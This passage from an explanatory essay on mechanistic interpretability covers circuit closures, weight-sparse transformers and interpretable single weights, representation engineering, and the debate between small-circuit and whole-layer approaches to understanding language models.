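The closure is useful as a record of dependencies, but it is not the best circuit. When Oskin kept only the closure and replaced everything else, the model gave the same word on 60% of 150 predictions. When he kept the same number of components, chosen only for their direct contribution to the word, it gave the same word on 65%. A separate search found sets of only eight components that could reproduce a word if the rest of the text was processed normally. Two searches with different starting points often found different sets, so these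 small sets aren't unique.

The 1.6% also understates the full dependence. Oskin doesn't trace what attention components read from earlier words, and these components make up between a third and three fifths of a closure. Tracing what they read would produce a much larger graph that covers the whole text.

### Models with few weights

Another way to keep outside influences visible is to change the model, as Gao and colleagues did at OpenAI by training sparse models. With the size of the model fixed, removing more weights improves the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has better circuits and predicts text better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To apply the approach to an ordinary model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with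 "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer.

A small, complete account of a circuit can predict mistakes in the full model. The sparse model's circuit for nested brackets detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the signal until the model closes a nested list as though it were flat. The full sparse model made this mistake with nothing ablated, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

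A circuit for one task still says little about what its weights do in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights across the kind of text each model was trained on. They removed a weight, found the words whose prediction changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

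recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and that restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002. Recovery is then 0.8. Restoring the weight everywhere else should have little effect on the loss, and the rule can apply to at most half of the text. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule scored at least 0.75 on both checks and held up on new text.

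By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse Python model were interpretable, as were 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter were interpretable in the sparse models. Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to understand, but most still lack a simple description, partly because many have effects too small to measure reliably.

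### Larger structures and whole representations

Some researchers look for structure above the level of circuits. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) compares this to anatomy, where people study organs as well as small blood vessels. One example is the families of similar units in vision models. The weights between two families vary in the same regular way as the units do, and understanding one member of a family is enough to understand most of the others. Related features also tend to connect to one another, so a map of the connections might divide a network into regions.

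Olah expected superposition to hide this structure in language models. If the later evidence that most neurons have one main job holds up, that obstacle is smaller than he thought. Some language models seem to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language, which would form a family that varies by word and by language. Most of Olah's examples, however, come from vision.

Top-down methods don't require researchers to analyse a model's individual parts or find a circuit first. Researchers start with a concept such as honesty, run the model on text that does and doesn't involve it, and look for a direction in a whole layer's activations that separates the two. They can then strengthen or weaken that direction and watch the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues named this approach representation engineering in 2023. Arora and colleagues mention a newer alternative, which is to train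 a language model to translate another model's activations into ordinary sentences. Both approaches can be applied directly to the questions people care about.

Their weakness is that information can be present in a layer without the model using it. Olah gives the example of a vision model where one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next detects dog heads. A researcher who looks for a "dog head" direction in the earlier layer will find one, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very well, but that layer may not have a dog-head feature.

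Interventions help to rule out such mistakes but can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a chosen set of directions can have the intended effect on a model's behaviour only because the change activates a normally dormant pathway.

### The dispute over scale

Olah and other defenders of small circuits see these problems as a reason to begin with small parts. Evidence for a plausible idea about a large network is easy to find, because so much of the computation is correlated with the idea. Claims about small circuits are easier to check. Olah thinks these claims should serve as axioms do in mathematics, where mathematicians rarely use them directly but can fall back on them when they doubt a larger claim.

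Critics reply that the parts themselves may be wrong. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which study one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will probably learn one feature for each of the four combinations, because then only one has to be active at a time, whereas separate colour and shape features would need two. The four features describe the activations accurately but misrepresent how the model uses them, and nothing in that layer would reveal the mistake.

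Defenders of studying one layer in isolation reply that researchers can change a feature and see whether the model responds, and that a breakdown into features can be readable even if it differs from the model's own. For example, if everything red is either a red square or a red circle, the combined effects of those two features give the effect of "red". Critics answer that a direction close to the real one would also produce a response, so the test doesn't distinguish the two. They add that if researchers have to study later layers to find the right features, studying one layer in isolation has failed.

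This leaves less disagreement than the post's title suggests. Apollo Research regards transcoders, which use information from more than one place in the network, as a step in the right direction, but doubts that the standard versions solve every case. The green features also support using such information, since only their downstream connections revealed which one mattered.

A different criticism is that circuits explain behaviours one at a time and leave the relations between them unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list what a good explanation should have, and find that interpretability methods often neglect what they call co-explanation:

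co-explanation = log [ P(all observations) / (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …) ]

Each P is the probability that the explanation gives to what researchers observed. If an explanation treats two behaviours as unrelated and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of both is 0.25 and the score is zero. If it traces both to one mechanism and gives them a joint probability of 0.4, the score is log 1.6, or about 0.47. An explanation with separate circuits for checking the colour of a banana and checking a sum would score zero. One based on Kamath and colleagues' finding that the same attention heads seem to do both would score higher.

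Olah answers that the goal is to understand relations between circuits, but that a solid understanding of individual circuits has to come first. Critics object that work done in this order may never reach the larger claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a case in which two groups studied the same small task and reached contradictory explanations, so even small claims can be harder to settle than defenders of this approach hope.

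Olah suggests that a theory of small parts would show its value by predicting where a broader rule breaks down. Gao and colleagues did this on a modest scale when they used the bracket circuit to find the long lists on which the models fail. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a behaviour as broad as honesty in a large model, and the top-down methods that address such behaviours directly don't explain how the model produces them.
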